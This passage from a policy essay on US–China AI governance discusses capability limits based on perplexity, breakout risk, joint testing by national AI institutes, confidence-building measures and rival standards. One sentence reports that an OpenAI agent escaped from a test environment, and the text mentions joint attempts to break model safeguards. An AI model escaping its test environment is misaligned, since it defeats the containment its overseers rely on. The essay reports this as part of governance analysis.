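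A common limit would also eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has reached a log-perplexity of 0.76 and the laggard 0.80, which puts the laggard about three months behind at the recent rate of progress. If both agree not to go below 0.76, the leader stops and the laggard catches up. Stafford and Trager's bargain, by contrast, keeps the gap constant. A laggard would find a common limit attractive, but a leading government that believes in keeping a healthy lead would probably refuse it. If the leader did agree, the two sides would end up equally capable, which would be dangerous.

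Both would also have better methods in reserve. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep looking for improvements under a limit on training, so unused discoveries would accumulate. Spies could steal them, or a company could abandon the limit and make up the lost progress very quickly. For states, this creates a risk of breakout, and neither side could see how much its rival had discovered. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on training methods too. Governments would find that far harder to verify than a limit on finished models, because a promising idea needs no large data centre until somebody uses it.

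A state's reasons for misreporting would depend on how others used the score. If the score only showed who was ahead, a government might exaggerate to deter an enemy or impress its allies, as Khrushchev did with missiles. If a high score also triggered a limit, the government would want to look weaker than it was. Inspectors would have to check for both overstated and understated scores.

### Joint testing by national institutes

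Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these have begun to develop common methods. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched an international network of such institutes. China was not a founding member.

The network's first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with published weights. The institutes examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts when answering questions about a given text. They found that apparently minor differences in method could change the results. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

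The American and British institutes, which belong to two close allies, did more sensitive work together than the wider group, which began with a model that anyone could download and topics that revealed few secrets. In late 2024 the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for abilities relevant to biology and cyberattacks.

This pattern suggests a way to include China. American and Chinese institutes could start by running the same tests on published models, including Chinese ones, and comparing the results. Neither side would have to open an unreleased model. They would learn whether they could agree on what a test shows, which any limit based on capability would require. But neither would learn how strong the unreleased models it fears from the other side are.

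### Safety methods that also add capability

Test methods and safety techniques resemble public goods, since one developer can use them without leaving less for others. Blomquist and colleagues explain that companies tend to spend too little on them because each company pays the whole cost of making its AI safer, while everyone shares the benefit. Each is therefore tempted to rely on the efforts of others. An agreed safety standard could make every company contribute.

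Some safety work also makes AI more powerful, and some requires powerful AI. A country that shares such work may give its rival capabilities with military uses, while a country without advanced models may be unable to apply what it receives. Blomquist and colleagues call this problem "entanglement" and treat it as one of the main obstacles to cooperation.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, were more optimistic. They treated performance and safety as separate lines of research, so rivals could cooperate on one while keeping the other to themselves. In their example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give bomb-building details is a safety measure.

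The example is clear because the safety measure only stops the model from doing something. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Kaplan describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A laboratory that explained how it makes models helpful, honest and harmless could hardly avoid helping others train models to solve science problems and write code. The perplexity debate therefore supports the view of Blomquist and colleagues, at least for training methods. Accident reports and many tests are easier to separate from capability, though a detailed test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

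### Confidence-building measures

Shoker and colleagues reported on a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California. The workshop looked for AI versions of Cold War confidence-building measures, which made each side's behaviour easier to predict. Governments had set up direct telephone lines, invited foreign observers to military exercises, exchanged data on troop movements and agreed on rules for navies that met at sea.

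For AI, the participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models and their risks, labels showing where digital content came from, joint exercises, joint attempts to break a model's safeguards, and shared datasets and tests. Such measures are usually voluntary, and two parties can start them without a treaty and easily abandon them. The participants thought this flexibility would attract states unwilling to stake their reputation on a formal agreement, but it also means that a government cannot rely on the measures when relations get worse.

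Companies have made the most progress on measures that need no foreign partner. They publish documents describing their new models and the risks they found. OpenAI has also disclosed that one of its agents escaped from a test environment. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These steps may reassure customers and regulators, and foreign governments can read the results, but the companies decide what to reveal.

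Agreements between the two governments have been narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance, but each side had its own reasons to comply, as with nuclear locks.

Measures such as hotlines can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. If an AI system malfunctioned and attacked a foreign network, a hotline would give the government responsible a chance to explain. It would not reduce the fear that the same government might gain a decisive advantage in two years.

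### Standards that favour one side

Whoever chooses a standard can use it against competitors. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of a few Chinese companies to get the technology. China presented the requirement as a security measure, while the United States saw it as protection for Chinese firms, and it could easily have been both. China postponed it indefinitely in 2004 after American protests.

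Measures of AI capability can also favour some developers over others. A limit on perplexity would restrict a developer that relied on pretraining more than one that relied on reinforcement learning. A limit on compute would favour the developer with the most efficient methods. OpenAI and Anthropic may sincerely disagree about which measure is best, but both would also be bound by the one chosen, as would competitors that had no part in choosing it. A Chinese laboratory asked to accept a limit based on passages from OpenAI's code would have good reason to ask for a different test.

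Blomquist and colleagues expect that a great power might supply safety standards on its own, because it would benefit enough to make the effort worthwhile. Other countries could benefit too. But the standards might mainly serve the country that wrote them and preserve its technological lead, and unilateral decisions could provoke more racing.

Rival groups of countries might also adopt rival standards. The White House Accord has only American signatories, while China's new organisation in Shanghai gives 29 countries another place to agree on rules. If each group published its tests, the other could run them on its own models, so their models could still be compared. However, a published test loses much of its value once developers train their models on the answers. The two sides would need a supply of fresh questions and someone they both trusted to keep them secret until the test.
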